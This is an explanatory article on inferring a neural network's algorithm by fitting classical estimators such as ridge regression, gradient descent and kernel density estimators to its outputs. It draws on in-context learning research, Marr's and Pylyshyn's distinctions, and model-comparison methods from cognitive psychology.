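# Fitting classical estimators to a neural network's outputs to infer its algorithm

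## What does it mean to say that a network implements a known algorithm?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many parameters, which an automatic training process adjusts to bring the outputs close to the desired ones. Nobody writes down the procedure the trained network uses to turn inputs into outputs, and it cannot be read directly from the parameters. One way to investigate it, called a behavioural fit, is to run a procedure that statisticians already understand, such as ridge regression or Bayesian updating, on the same inputs and adjust its settings until its outputs match the network's as closely as possible. When the match is close, researchers often conclude that the network "implements" or "has learned" the procedure, which can be a weak claim or a very strong one depending on what they mean.

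Much of this work concerns in-context learning, in which a trained network adapts to examples in its input without any change to its parameters. For example, a language model given a few French words with their English translations, followed by another French word, will usually supply the translation. This ability is hard to study cleanly in ordinary language, so in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, only on artificial regression problems.

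### The regression set-up

Each problem starts from a hidden linear function, f(x) = w·x, where x is a list of d numbers, w is a list of d weights, and w·x is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Garg and colleagues used d = 20 and drew the inputs and weights at random from a bell curve centred on zero. The network takes a context of k pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ), where each label y is the value of f at that x, followed by a query x, and predicts the query's label.

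Each problem has a new weight vector, so memorizing old ones would help little. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best of the 32 million weight vectors from training would give an average error of about 0.2 on a new problem. The network's error after 40 examples was below 0.001, so they concluded that the network encodes some algorithm for learning linear functions.

If the context is fixed, the network's output is a function of the query, and a different context yields a different function. The network therefore maps datasets to predictions. An estimator in statistics is a rule of the same kind, so the two can be compared.

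### Four estimators

Let X be the table with one example's input in each row, and y the column of labels. Ridge regression picks the weights that minimise

Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets how heavily large weights count against a solution. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, give the minimum in closed form, with I for the identity matrix:

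w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares (OLS), w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. With fewer examples than weights, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly and the inverse does not exist. The OLS solution is then the perfect fit with the smallest weights, which is also the limit of the ridge solution as λ shrinks towards zero.

Gradient descent starts from a guess, usually zero, and repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. With step size α, one step is

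w′ = w − 2α[Xᵀ(Xw − y) + λw]

The Bayesian predictor begins from a probability distribution over the weights. Suppose that each weight has, before any data arrive, a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and that each label carries normal noise with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability of w given the context is proportional to

exp(−Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² / 2σ²) × exp(−‖w‖² / 2τ²)

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2σ² leaves, up to a constant, Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖². This is the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ², the noise variance over the prior variance. The ridge solution is therefore the most probable weight vector. Since the posterior is itself a normal distribution, its peak is also its mean:

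w = (XᵀX + (σ²/τ²)I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The posterior mean has the lowest expected squared error of any predictor on such problems. A network whose outputs match ridge regression at this λ matches the Bayesian predictor equally well, so the outputs can't determine which of the two names to use.

For example, with a single weight and two data points, (x, y) = (1, 2) and (2, 3), XᵀX is 1 + 4 = 5 and Xᵀy is 2 + 6 = 8. OLS gives 8/5 = 1.6. Ridge regression with λ = 1 gives 8/6, or about 1.33, which is also the posterior mean when noise and prior have equal variance. Gradient descent from zero, with no penalty and α = 0.05, gives 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5 in its first four steps, halving the remaining distance to 1.6 each time.

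### Three claims of different strength

In its weakest sense, "implements" means that the network's outputs match the estimator's, within some tolerance, on the contexts and queries that the researchers tried. A stronger claim is that the two compute the same function, and so would agree on every context and query. The strongest claim is that the network also goes through the same steps as the estimator.

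Two estimators can agree in every tested context and still be different functions. After two steps, the gradient descent above reaches a weight of 1.2. Ridge regression with λ = 5/3 gives the same weight, 8/(5 + 5/3) = 1.2, and the two agree for every possible set of labels as long as the squared inputs add up to 5. A researcher who tested only such contexts would find no difference. But if the inputs are 2 and 4 and the labels are 3 and 6, which a weight of 1.5 fits exactly, ridge regression gives about 1.38 and two steps of gradient descent give 0.

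Comparing outputs can establish that a network and an algorithm compute the same function, but only on a finite list of inputs. Sohail and Ali (2025), in *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity*, note that no general procedure can decide whether two programs always agree over an infinite set, and there are infinitely many possible regression contexts. Trained networks are also approximate. The one Garg and colleagues built stayed accurate for queries up to about twice their usual size and slowly got worse beyond that, so a realistic claim about the function must specify a range of inputs and an error tolerance.

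Two procedures can also compute the same function by different steps. For example, one can find the OLS weights by forming XᵀX, inverting it (or taking its pseudoinverse if it has no inverse) and multiplying by Xᵀy, or by running gradient descent from zero, with a small enough step, until the weights stop changing. When many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, both methods give the smallest one. Gradient descent reaches it because every update is a combination of the input vectors, and the smallest perfect fit is the only one built from those alone. Gradient descent produces a series of improving weight vectors and never forms an inverse, while the direct method has no estimate of the weights until its last multiplication.

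Akyürek and colleagues describe another method, which uses the Sherman–Morrison formula to update the inverse one example at a time. They proved that a transformer could carry out a single step of either gradient descent or this update. Their construction for gradient descent needs internal storage proportional to d, while the one for the inverse needs storage proportional to d² because it has to hold a matrix. The two algorithms would therefore require the network to contain different things, even where its outputs don't reveal which one it uses.

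### Marr's levels and Pylyshyn's two kinds of equivalence

Cognitive scientists met the same problem with people, whose behaviour is far easier to record than its causes. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of a book on vision, Marr (1982) separates three levels at which one can understand an information-processing machine, using a supermarket cash register as the example. The computational theory describes what the register computes and why. It computes addition because shoppers expect, for instance, that the order of the goods will not change the bill and that returning an item will cancel its price, and conditions like these define addition. The level of representation and algorithm describes how the register adds. It might use Arabic numerals, add the last digits first and carry. The hardware level describes the physical parts, which can differ even when the algorithm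 is the same, since a child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's circuits. Marr was not committed to exactly three levels, and an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), has four.

In Marr's terms, "OLS" names a function and belongs to the computational level, while matrix inversion and gradient descent are algorithms for computing it. Akyürek and colleagues ask in their title which learning algorithm a network uses, but they place their comparisons of outputs at the computational level. They treat the algorithmic level as a separate question and investigate it by looking inside the network.

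In *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguishes weak from strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they have the same input-output behaviour. Strong equivalence also requires them to run the same algorithm on the same functional architecture, which is the set of basic operations that a system performs without breaking them down further. The architecture matters because imitating each step of an algorithm with other operations can change how the whole algorithm behaves. Pylyshyn gives the example of looking up a symbol in a table. The number of steps hardly depends on the size of the table if the machine can fetch a symbol by name, but it grows with the square of the number of entries on a Turing machine, which has to work along a tape.

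From this Pylyshyn derived a test called complexity equivalence. As the input changes, the time, memory or other resources that the two processes use must change in the same way. Passing this test is necessary for strong equivalence but not sufficient.

A common objection was that psychologists can observe only behaviour, and so can never establish more than weak equivalence. Pylyshyn replied that any finite set of observations fits countless theories, in physics as much as in psychology, and that scientists choose among them by favouring general laws with few free parameters. He also distinguished between two kinds of behavioural evidence. A person's answer to a problem is what the model must produce, while the time the person took is indirect evidence about the process. A model that merely printed the correct reaction time next to each answer would therefore explain nothing.

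*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* takes the opposite side, arguing that reaction times and verbal reports cannot decide between computational models unless the states in those models correspond to types of brain state. This sceptical position looks stronger for neural networks than it did for people, at least on timing. A standard transformer passes every query through the same number of layers, however hard the problem is, so researchers can infer almost nothing about its steps from its running time on contexts of equal length. But they can record every internal activation of a network, which no psychologist could do with a brain.

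Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, apply the distinction to Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices better than models designed for the particular tasks. Yet it often continues to fit those choices when experimenters remove the task instructions or make them misleading. Richardson and colleagues conclude that it is at most weakly equivalent to human cognition. Even that may be generous, since people without instructions would presumably choose differently. (They use "strong equivalence" for a looser likeness of process, and call Pylyshyn's standard "hard equivalence".)

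### Why "the same algorithm" has no agreed definition

The claim about steps has its own difficulty, because there is no generally accepted rule for when two procedures count as the same algorithm. Pylyshyn remarked that computer science had no well-developed theory of this. The logician Richard Shore later posed finding a definition as an open problem, and Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that none exists.

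People can disagree about whether two procedures are the same algorithm. Euclid found the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction, and modern textbooks use division. Most mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm", although the division version needs fewer steps. On a simple enough machine, division is just repeated subtraction, so the difference disappears. The answer also depends on purpose, since two programs that trade running time against memory are different algorithms only to someone short of memory.

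Their most damaging argument uses a chain of small changes. The sorting method quicksort picks a pivot from the list, and some versions use the median of three elements. Using five elements instead of three hardly makes a new algorithm, nor does using seven instead of five, but eventually the median covers the whole list and finding it is almost as much work as sorting. If each version is the same algorithm as the next, the first and last should also be the same, and they plainly are not.

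Regression has chains like this. In the one-weight example, one chain gradually raises the step size of gradient descent from 0.05 to 0.1. At 0.1, the first step from zero lands exactly on 1.6, because it multiplies 8 by 1/5, the inverse of XᵀX. With more weights, one can replace the step size with a matrix and gradually change that matrix until it equals ½(XᵀX)⁻¹. The factor of 2 in the update rule cancels the ½, so a single step from zero gives the closed-form solution. There is no obvious point along the way where gradient descent ends and matrix inversion begins.

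In response, several authors have given up on a yes-or-no answer to whether two programs implement the same algorithm. Yanofsky (2006), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, groups programs that are "essentially the same" and accepts that the grouping is subjective. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) proposes a family of relations that each capture the intuitive idea of sameness to some degree. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which shares its main title with the paper by Blass and colleagues, defines a distance between programs. Sohail and Ali define four levels of equivalence for written code, from weakest to strictest: the same outputs, the same compiled instructions, the same syntax tree and the same text. At the weakest level, a program that searches millions of number pairs and returns 181 is equivalent to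 one that just returns 181.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hold that whether two networks implement the same algorithm depends on the level of abstraction chosen to describe them. If a network is described as a single step from input to output, any network with the same outputs counts as implementing the same algorithm, but if the description includes every parameter, only an identical copy does.

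Sun and Toneva tested a measure that lies between these extremes on 600 transformers, all built to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers followed six hand-designed procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and every one was at least 96% accurate. They scored how similar the internal representations of different versions were. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Transformers that behaved almost identically therefore differed internally to varying, measurable degrees.

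Claims about a network's steps can still be meaningful without a definition, but anyone who makes such a claim has to say which steps they mean. "The network performs gradient descent" becomes testable once it means, for example, that successive layers hold successive estimates of the weights.

### Why the answer matters

The steps a network follows matter even to someone who only wants to predict its outputs, because tests never cover the whole function and the steps are one of the few grounds for predicting the rest. Marr observed that different algorithms for the same task tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. He and the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio had devised two algorithms for matching the images from the two eyes, both based on the same computational theory, and experiments on human perception showed that the brain does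 not use the first.

The same holds for the two estimators that agreed whenever the squared inputs added up to 5. A researcher who knew that one of them took gradient steps of size 0.05 could have predicted that larger inputs would make these steps overshoot, and that with inputs of 2 and 4 the estimate would swing between 3 and 0 forever. Knowing only that the estimators agreed would have given the researcher no reason to expect this.

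## How is an estimator fitted to a network's outputs?

To fit an estimator to a network, a researcher first chooses contexts and records the network's predictions on them. The researcher then picks a family of estimators with adjustable parameters, such as ridge regression with its λ, and a way to measure the distance between an estimator's predictions and the network's. A computer searches for the parameter values that minimize this distance. Finally, the researcher works out how precisely the network's outputs determine those values.

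### Contexts and predictions

The most useful contexts are those on which the candidate estimators disagree. With a single weight, ridge regression gives w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ). If a context has Σx² = 500 and Σxy = 800, λ = 0 gives 1.6 and λ = 0.5 gives 1.598, a difference that small errors in the network's outputs would hide. If the sums are instead 5 and 8, the same two values of λ give 1.6 and 1.45. Akyürek and colleagues averaged several of their comparisons over contexts with fewer examples than weights, where the data alone don't determine the weights and the estimators can therefore differ.

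Recording a prediction is easy when the network outputs a single number, as the regression transformers do. A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A token is a piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a digit. To turn these probabilities into probabilities for numbers, the researcher must know how the model divides numbers into tokens. Bao, Boullé and colleagues (2025), in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics*, chose models such as Llama-3, which has one token for each three-digit number, so that a single pass through the network gives the probability of every value. Other models, including Gemma 3, use one token per digit.

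*LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (Liu, Boullé and colleagues, 2024) introduces Hierarchy-PDF, an algorithm for models that work digit by digit. The possible first digits divide the number line into ten wide bins, and the model assigns a probability to each. The algorithm then appends each first digit to the prompt and reads the model's probabilities for the second digit, which divides each wide bin into ten narrow ones. If the model gives 3 a probability of 0.4 as the first digit, and gives 7 a probability of 0.2 after a 3, the probability of 37 is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

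A full set of probabilities takes ten passes through the network for a two-digit number and a hundred for a three-digit one. Liu and colleagues reduced this computation by storing the network's intermediate results for the part the prompts share, since the prompts differ only in their last tokens. They also avoided dividing improbable bins into finer ones.

This extraction keeps only the probabilities of the digits and rescales them to add up to one, so a model that gave half its probability to a letter or a line break would look the same as one that gave all of it to digits. Probably little information is lost after the first few numbers, since Bao and colleagues found that their models consistently put commas in the right places after as few as five values. The researcher also has to choose a temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The usual choice is 1, which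 leaves them unchanged.

### Measuring the distance

The simplest measure for regression is the squared prediction difference. Akyürek and colleagues define it for two learning algorithms A₁ and A₂ as

SPD = E[(A₁(D)(x′) − A₂(D)(x′))²]

where D is a random context, x′ a random query, A(D)(x′) the prediction that A makes for x′ after seeing D, and E the average over both. Because it is an average, it ignores where the disagreements lie. A network that is off by 0.1 on every query has an SPD of 0.01 from the estimator, and so does one that agrees exactly on 99 queries out of 100 and is off by 1 on the last. The second network might be following a different rule for a rare kind of input, and the SPD would give no sign of it.

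Their other measure, the implicit linear weight difference, compares weights instead of predictions. A network has no weight vector to read off, so the researcher shows it a context, collects its predictions on a batch of new queries, and finds the weights w that fit those predictions best by least squares. These are its implied weights. The measure is the squared distance between the implied weights of the two algorithms, averaged over contexts:

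ILWD = E‖w₁ − w₂‖²

The fitted weight vector does not capture any part of the network's behaviour that is not linear in the query. If a network's outputs were nearly linear for most queries but levelled off for large ones, the fit would still produce a weight vector, and the levelling off would only slightly change the vector's size.

The two measures are more informative together. Suppose that the entries of each query are independent, with mean zero and variance one, as in the experiments that Akyürek and colleagues ran. The network's prediction is then w₁·x′ + r, where w₁ is its implied weight vector and r is a remainder uncorrelated with x′. If the estimator is linear with weights w₂, averaging the squared difference over many queries gives

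SPD = ILWD + E[r²]

An SPD well above the ILWD therefore shows that the network is not behaving as a linear predictor, so no choice of λ or step size will make the estimator match its outputs.

When the network outputs a whole probability distribution, comparing only its mean with the estimator's would ignore how uncertain each of them is. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the distributions bin by bin. If p is the network's distribution and q the estimator's,

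KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The KL divergence is the average penalty, on a logarithmic scale, for using q to predict numbers drawn from p. Swapping p and q generally changes the result, which is infinite if q is zero in any bin where p is not. It doesn't depend on how q's probability is divided among the bins where p is zero.

The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities:

H(p, q) = √(½ Σ (√p − √q)²)

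It gives the same value in either order and always lies between 0, for identical distributions, and 1, for distributions with no bin in common. For example, let p give three bins the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and let q give them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. KL(p‖q) is 0.35 and KL(q‖p) is infinite, while the Hellinger distance is 0.38 both ways. For two nearly identical distributions the KL divergence is about four times the squared Hellinger distance, in either order, so the choice between them matters most when the fit is poor. (The Bhattacharyya distance, which Liu and colleagues used in the earlier study, is −log(1 − H²) and so ranks fits in the same order as the Hellinger distance.)

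Both measures ignore the order of the bins. If a network assigns all its probability to 50 as the next number, the Hellinger distance is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite whether the estimator assigns all its probability to 51 or to 99.

None of these measures has a set threshold for a match, and the best-fitting estimator in a family can still fit badly. Akyürek and colleagues found that one step of gradient descent was the closest match to a single-layer transformer, but not a good one in absolute terms.

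### A small ridge example

Suppose a network is given a context A, for which Σx² = 5 and Σxy = 8, and its predictions imply a weight of 1.45. Ridge regression gives a weight of 8 / (5 + λ), which equals 1.45 when λ = 0.52. This match is not yet evidence that the network uses ridge regression, because we could match any weight between 0 and 1.6 by choosing λ.

In a second context, B, the sums are 2 and 3 and the implied weight is 1.20. Solving 1.20 = 3 / (2 + λ) gives λ = 0.50. The test is whether the two values of λ nearly agree, as they do here. The method doesn't force them to agree, and they would probably be far apart if the network were doing something quite different.

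One step of gradient descent from zero gives a weight of 2αΣxy. It too can fit either context perfectly if the researcher chooses the step size α separately for each, 0.09 for context A and 0.20 for context B. But the step size from A predicts a weight of 0.54 in B, less than half of the actual 1.20. A single step with a fixed step size therefore describes this network poorly.

In practice a researcher fits all the contexts at once. The λ that minimises the total squared error in the two weights is 0.504, which gives weights of 1.453 in A and 1.198 in B. This λ is closer to the value from B because raising λ by 0.1 lowers the weight by about 0.046 in B and by 0.026 in A.

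The same sensitivities show how precise the estimate is. If each implied weight could be wrong by 0.01, the value of λ from context A could be wrong by about 0.04 and the value from context B by about 0.02, so the gap between 0.52 and 0.50 is within the expected error. The joint estimate is 0.504, with an error of about 0.02. Software calculates these errors from how steeply the distance rises on each side of its minimum. With several parameters, the second derivatives of the distance form a matrix called the Hessian, whose inverse, scaled by the size of the errors, gives the uncertainties.

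A trained network usually gives the same output every time it sees the same input, so there may be no random noise from which to get the figure of 0.01 used in these error bars, and the researcher has to estimate it from the remaining misfit. The error bars are also valid only if the network belongs to the family. A sharp minimum means that one value of λ fits clearly better than its neighbours, which can happen even when they all fit badly.

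### Fitting a kernel density estimator to LLaMA-2

Liu, Boullé and colleagues, who developed the Hierarchy-PDF algorithm, used it for a much larger fit later the same year in *Density estimation with LLMs* (2024). They studied how language models estimate a probability distribution from a sample of numbers drawn from it, working mainly with LLaMA-2, a family of Meta models trained on ordinary text.

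Each prompt was a comma-separated list of two-digit numbers, with no instructions. The researchers drew the numbers independently from a distribution they had chosen. The model predicts the next number at every point in the list, so one prompt yields a predicted distribution after one number, after two, and so on up to 200. Hierarchy-PDF turned each prediction into 100 probabilities, one for each number from 00 to 99.

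Liu and colleagues first mapped these predictions using intensive principal component analysis (InPCA). It computes a distance between every pair of distributions and places each distribution as a point in a few dimensions, so that the distances between points match the computed ones as closely as possible. As the model reads more numbers, its prediction traces a path across the map. The researchers could plot the paths of standard methods on the same map by giving those methods the same numbers.

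The LLaMA-2 models all followed similar paths, which differed from those of a histogram and a kernel density estimator (KDE) with Gaussian bumps. A map like this can show that two methods behave differently, but it doesn't give a formula for what the model does, so Liu and colleagues turned to a more flexible family of estimators.

A KDE places a bump on each observed number and averages the bumps:

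p(x) = (1/n) Σ K(x − xᵢ)

The fitted family uses a bump K(u) proportional to exp(−|u/h|ˢ), where the bandwidth h sets its width and the exponent s sets its shape. With s = 2 the bump is a bell curve, and with s = 1 it comes to a point and falls away exponentially on both sides. Below 1 the point becomes a spike and the tails become very long. Between a distance of h and 10h, the bump falls by a factor of about 8,000 when s = 1, but by only about a quarter when s = 0.1.

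At each context length, Liu and colleagues searched for the bandwidth h and shape s that minimised the Hellinger distance between the KDE and the model's distribution, and took error bars from the inverse Hessian. The two resulting curves show how h and s change as the context grows.

LLaMA-2's bandwidth h fell faster than n^(−1/5), the classical rate for a smooth distribution. That rate balances two errors. Wide bumps blur the true distribution, which adds a squared error proportional to h⁴, while narrow bumps make the estimate depend heavily on the particular sample, which adds an error proportional to 1/(nh). The total is smallest when h shrinks as n^(−1/5), so going from 10 observations to 200 reduces the best bandwidth by only 45%. The faster decline means that LLaMA-2 came to rely on the individual numbers more quickly than the classical rule would. The comparison is inexact because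 the rule assumes a bump of constant shape, and the shape of LLaMA-2's bump changed.

The fitted shape parameter rose from about 0.1 to about 1 over the prompt, and its error bars grew. For a Gaussian KDE, it would have stayed at 2. A value near 0.1 at the start of the prompt means the model gave extra probability to exact repeats of the numbers it had seen and spread the rest widely. Later, the kernel became closer to a Gaussian, though it was still pointed.

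### Could the family have fitted anything?

A flexible enough family will fit any network, so Liu and colleagues ran the same procedure on methods they already understood. When they gave it the outputs of a Gaussian KDE, it recovered the right kernel. It failed on a Bayesian histogram, which adds a small constant to the count in every bin before turning the counts into probabilities. An observation of 37 then raises the probability of 37 alone, not of nearby values such as 38. Even a kernel with a small s, which has a somewhat similar pattern with a spike and long tails, could not reproduce the histogram's outputs.

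This failure makes the success with LLaMA-2 more meaningful because it shows that the procedure can reject at least one reasonable method of density estimation. The fits to LLaMA-2 were close but not exact. Liu and colleagues also applied their methods to two other language model families, Gemma and Mistral, and to random and heavy-tailed target distributions.

They describe their kernel model as capturing much of LLaMA-2's behaviour with only two parameters. That is true of any single prediction. The positions of the model's bumps come from the prompt, so they need no parameters. A distribution over 100 bins has 99 free dimensions, because the last probability follows from the rest. Two parameters cannot fit every such distribution, so a good fit at one context length is a real finding.

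The procedure chooses a new h and s at every context length, so a path of 200 predictions uses up to 400 fitted values rather than two. These describe 200 × 99 = 19,800 numbers, but most of those numbers are far from independent, because one more observation changes the prediction only slightly and neighbouring bins tend to have similar probabilities. The outputs therefore probably provide far fewer than 19,800 independent tests of the kernel model.

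In the ridge example, the evidence came from using the same λ in two contexts, and gradient descent failed because it needed a different step size in each. The density fit is not subject to that test because it may use a different kernel after every number. Smooth curves for h and s would count in its favour, but one would also expect them from fitting almost any model to predictions that change gradually.

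A stricter version would replace the 200 pairs with a rule that has perhaps four or five parameters. For instance, h might equal a constant times n to some power, and s might rise along a simple curve. The researcher could estimate the parameters from prompts drawn from one distribution, then predict the model's outputs for other distributions and for context lengths left out of the fit. Silverman's rule, a classical example that Liu and colleagues also considered, sets the bandwidth of a Gaussian KDE from the spread of the data and the number of observations, with no parameters to fit. If a similar rule predicted LLaMA-2's outputs, that would be much stronger evidence that the model has a definite procedure for density estimation.

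### The proposed "dispersive induction head"

Liu and colleagues also suggested that a transformer might produce such bumps with a variant of the induction head. An induction head is a circuit that spans two attention layers, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions in the text. It finds an earlier place in the text that resembles the current one and raises the probability of the token that came next there. If that token was 37, an ordinary induction head would raise the probability of 37. The suggested "dispersive" version would also raise the probability of nearby numbers, with h and s describing how far the effect spreads.

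This was still a hypothesis, because they had fitted the outputs but had not located such a head inside LLaMA-2. They left that for future work. Part of the spread could also have a less interesting explanation, which is how the model writes numbers. It produces 37 as a 3 followed by a 7, so a circuit that copied only the first digit would raise the probability of every number from 30 to 39 without representing numerical closeness. Such a circuit would treat 39 and 40 as unrelated, since they share neither digit. Comparing how far the bumps spread within a range such as 30 to 39 with how far they spread past its ends would help to separate the two explanations.

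Later research has found induction heads that do more than copy exact matches. The head most similar to the proposed one appears in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026), which trains small transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last k tokens. The obvious way to estimate these probabilities is to find every earlier occurrence of the last k tokens and count which tokens followed. When k is large, exact matches are rare, so the counts are too small to be reliable.

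D'Angelo and colleagues proved that a two-layer induction circuit can also use partial matches. In the simplest version, each earlier position i gets a weight wᵢ = e^(βj), where j is the number of the k tokens that match, and the probability of token m is

(c/V + the sum of wᵢ over positions where m came next) / (c + the sum of all wᵢ)

Here V is the size of the vocabulary and β depends on the scale of the attention weights. The constant c comes from a special token at the start of the sequence and is zero without it. With k = 2 and β = 3, a full match has a weight of about 403, a half match about 20, and no match 1. As β grows, the circuit approaches strict counting. The trained transformers developed the attention patterns that this construction predicts.

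This is a soft induction head, but it doesn't smooth across nearby values, as the density study would require. How well an earlier position matches determines how much it contributes, but its whole contribution goes to the exact token that came next there, so a 37 in the prompt never raises the probability of 38. If β is zero, every position has the same weight and the formula becomes a Bayesian histogram with c/V added to each count, which is the estimator that the kernel family failed to imitate. The result therefore makes it more plausible that attention can do statistical smoothing, but it doesn't support the particular kind that Liu and colleagues proposed.

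Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a closer analogue in language models. Besides the heads that copy single tokens, they identified "concept-level" induction heads that copy whole words and contribute to tasks such as translation. When they disabled the token-level heads, the models paraphrased text instead of copying it word for word. A paraphrase is near the original in meaning, somewhat as 38 is near 37 in size, so some heads do copy approximately. But these experiments used words, and it seems that no one has tested whether any head spreads probability over neighbouring numbers.

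### The same task on newer models

Later papers have mostly repeated the kernel interpretation without checking it. *Transformers as Unsupervised Learning Algorithms* (2025), for example, cites it in a review of earlier work before turning to a theoretical question about mixtures of bell curves. Bao and colleagues, including all four researchers who wrote the density study, later gave newer models, among them Llama-3, Phi-4 and SmolLM3, numerical solutions of physical equations to continue. They tracked the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. The models first imitated the format of the text, then made high-entropy predictions, and finally settled on confident ones. These results describe how the predictions develop but do not identify an estimator.

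In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) come closest to repeating the density study. They gave Llama-3.2 lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from normal distributions. The model has a single token for each of these numbers, so they did not need Hierarchy-PDF, and the first-digit explanation for the spread is no longer persuasive. They mainly studied how the model represents the distribution internally and did not refit the kernel family, but two of their findings are relevant to it.

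After about 100 numbers from a distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100, the model's output closely matched that distribution. A histogram of 100 such numbers would still be uneven, so Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the model is biased towards normal distributions. That would make it more like an estimator that fits the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution than like a KDE, which assumes no particular form.

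The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a KDE with wide bumps also gives a smooth curve. For these 100 numbers, the usual form of Silverman's rule would give a bandwidth of about 42, and the resulting estimate would have a standard deviation of about 108, compared with the true value of 100. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing both fits directly, preferably on samples from a clearly non-normal distribution.

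The other finding is harder to reconcile with the kernel model. Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama-3.2 a thousand numbers with a mean of 300, then switched to a mean of 700. The mean of the model's predictions moved quickly to 700, but their spread widened at first and took about 300 tokens to return to the right value. They compared the model with an ideal Bayesian observer that assumes all the numbers come from one normal distribution. A hundred numbers after the switch, that observer's estimate of the mean would be only (1,000 × 300 + 100 × 700) / 1,100, or about 336.

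A KDE has the same problem. Its bumps are symmetric and equally weighted, so the mean of its estimate is the average of the numbers seen so far, whatever the values of h and s. (Cutting off the tails at 0 and 999 would move the mean slightly, but not nearly as far as 700.) This problem didn't arise in the original study because all the numbers in a prompt came from the same distribution. To describe the newer model, the family would need at least one more parameter, for how quickly old numbers lose influence. Even that parameter might have to vary within a prompt, since Llama-3.2 adapted faster and faster when the mean switched back and forth several times.

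## How do researchers choose between competing estimators?

Researchers can compare estimators by how closely each one fits the network's outputs, but the one with the smallest misfit may still describe the network badly, or may fit best only because it can fit almost anything. Cognitive psychologists faced both problems when they fitted rival models to human choices, and most of the remedies come from their work.

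### Baselines and ceilings

A ranking compares only the candidates that researchers tested, and Wilson and Collins (2019) note in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* that any list omits infinitely many other models. The best candidate can therefore still fit poorly, as happened with the single-layer transformer that no candidate matched well. Some published scores are useful only for ranking. For example, *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) fits models of choice to language models and people playing slot-machine games. Its cross-validation scores show which choice model predicts best, but not whether any of them predicts well.

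It helps to compare an absolute measure against two baselines, a trivial rule and a competent one with no fitted parameters. In the regression set-up with 20 weights, if inputs and weights have variance one, the labels have a variance of 20. A rule that always predicts zero would therefore have a squared prediction difference of about 20 from an accurate network. If ridge regression had a difference of 0.2, it would remove 99% of that. But ordinary least squares, which has no fitted parameters, might reach 0.25 on the same contexts. Most of ridge regression's agreement with the network would then show only that the network solves the task.

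The top of the scale is the ceiling, the best score that any model could reach. When the answers come from people, the ceiling is well below perfect agreement. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, used an experiment in which 30 people saw the same 1,000 sets of three images and picked the odd one out. The majority choice of the other 29 matched a person's answer only 67.8% of the time. For a network that always returns the same number for the same input, the ceiling is perfect agreement. The ceiling is lower if a researcher samples answers from a language model, but the researcher can calculate it exactly from the model's probabilities. For example, if the language model's most likely option always has a probability of 0.7, no rule can correctly predict more than 70% of the answers on average.

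Without a ceiling, scores for different networks are hard to compare. Wilson and Collins simulated two learners, one that could see which stimulus was present and one that could not. The model of the seeing learner predicted the blind learner's choices better than the seeing learner's own, because the blind learner chose less randomly.

A model can also predict behaviour well without being able to produce it. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, simulated a learner choosing between two symbols, one rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the rates swapped after 15 trials. They fitted two simple models to its choices. One repeated the previous choice with some fixed probability and ignored rewards. The other tended to repeat a choice after a win and switch after a loss. The repetition model fitted better because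 the learner usually repeated its previous choice. But when they ran each model on its own, the repetition model could not respond to the swap.

The same problem arises with language models that make a series of choices or continue a series of numbers. A rule that copies the last value can score well when it is given the network's real previous outputs at every step. Running the rule on its own outputs exposes the problem. Palminteri and colleagues would reject any model whose simulations fail to reproduce the effect of interest, whatever its rank. In their survey of about 300 recent studies, mostly of learning and decision-making, fewer than a fifth ran such simulations.

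### Held-out contexts and penalties

Adding a parameter to an estimator can never worsen its best fit to the data used for fitting. In the earlier example, gradient descent could match both contexts only because it had a separate step size for each.

The most direct remedy is to fit the parameters on some contexts and score the estimator on others. The researcher should hold out whole contexts, not just some queries from each, because queries about the same context share the same implied weights. An estimator with one parameter per context would therefore still do well on held-out queries from the contexts used for fitting. Testing on held-out contexts of the same kind can also miss important failures. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) searched for models of a simulated zebrafish brain and found that some with the best test accuracy failed on unfamiliar stimuli.

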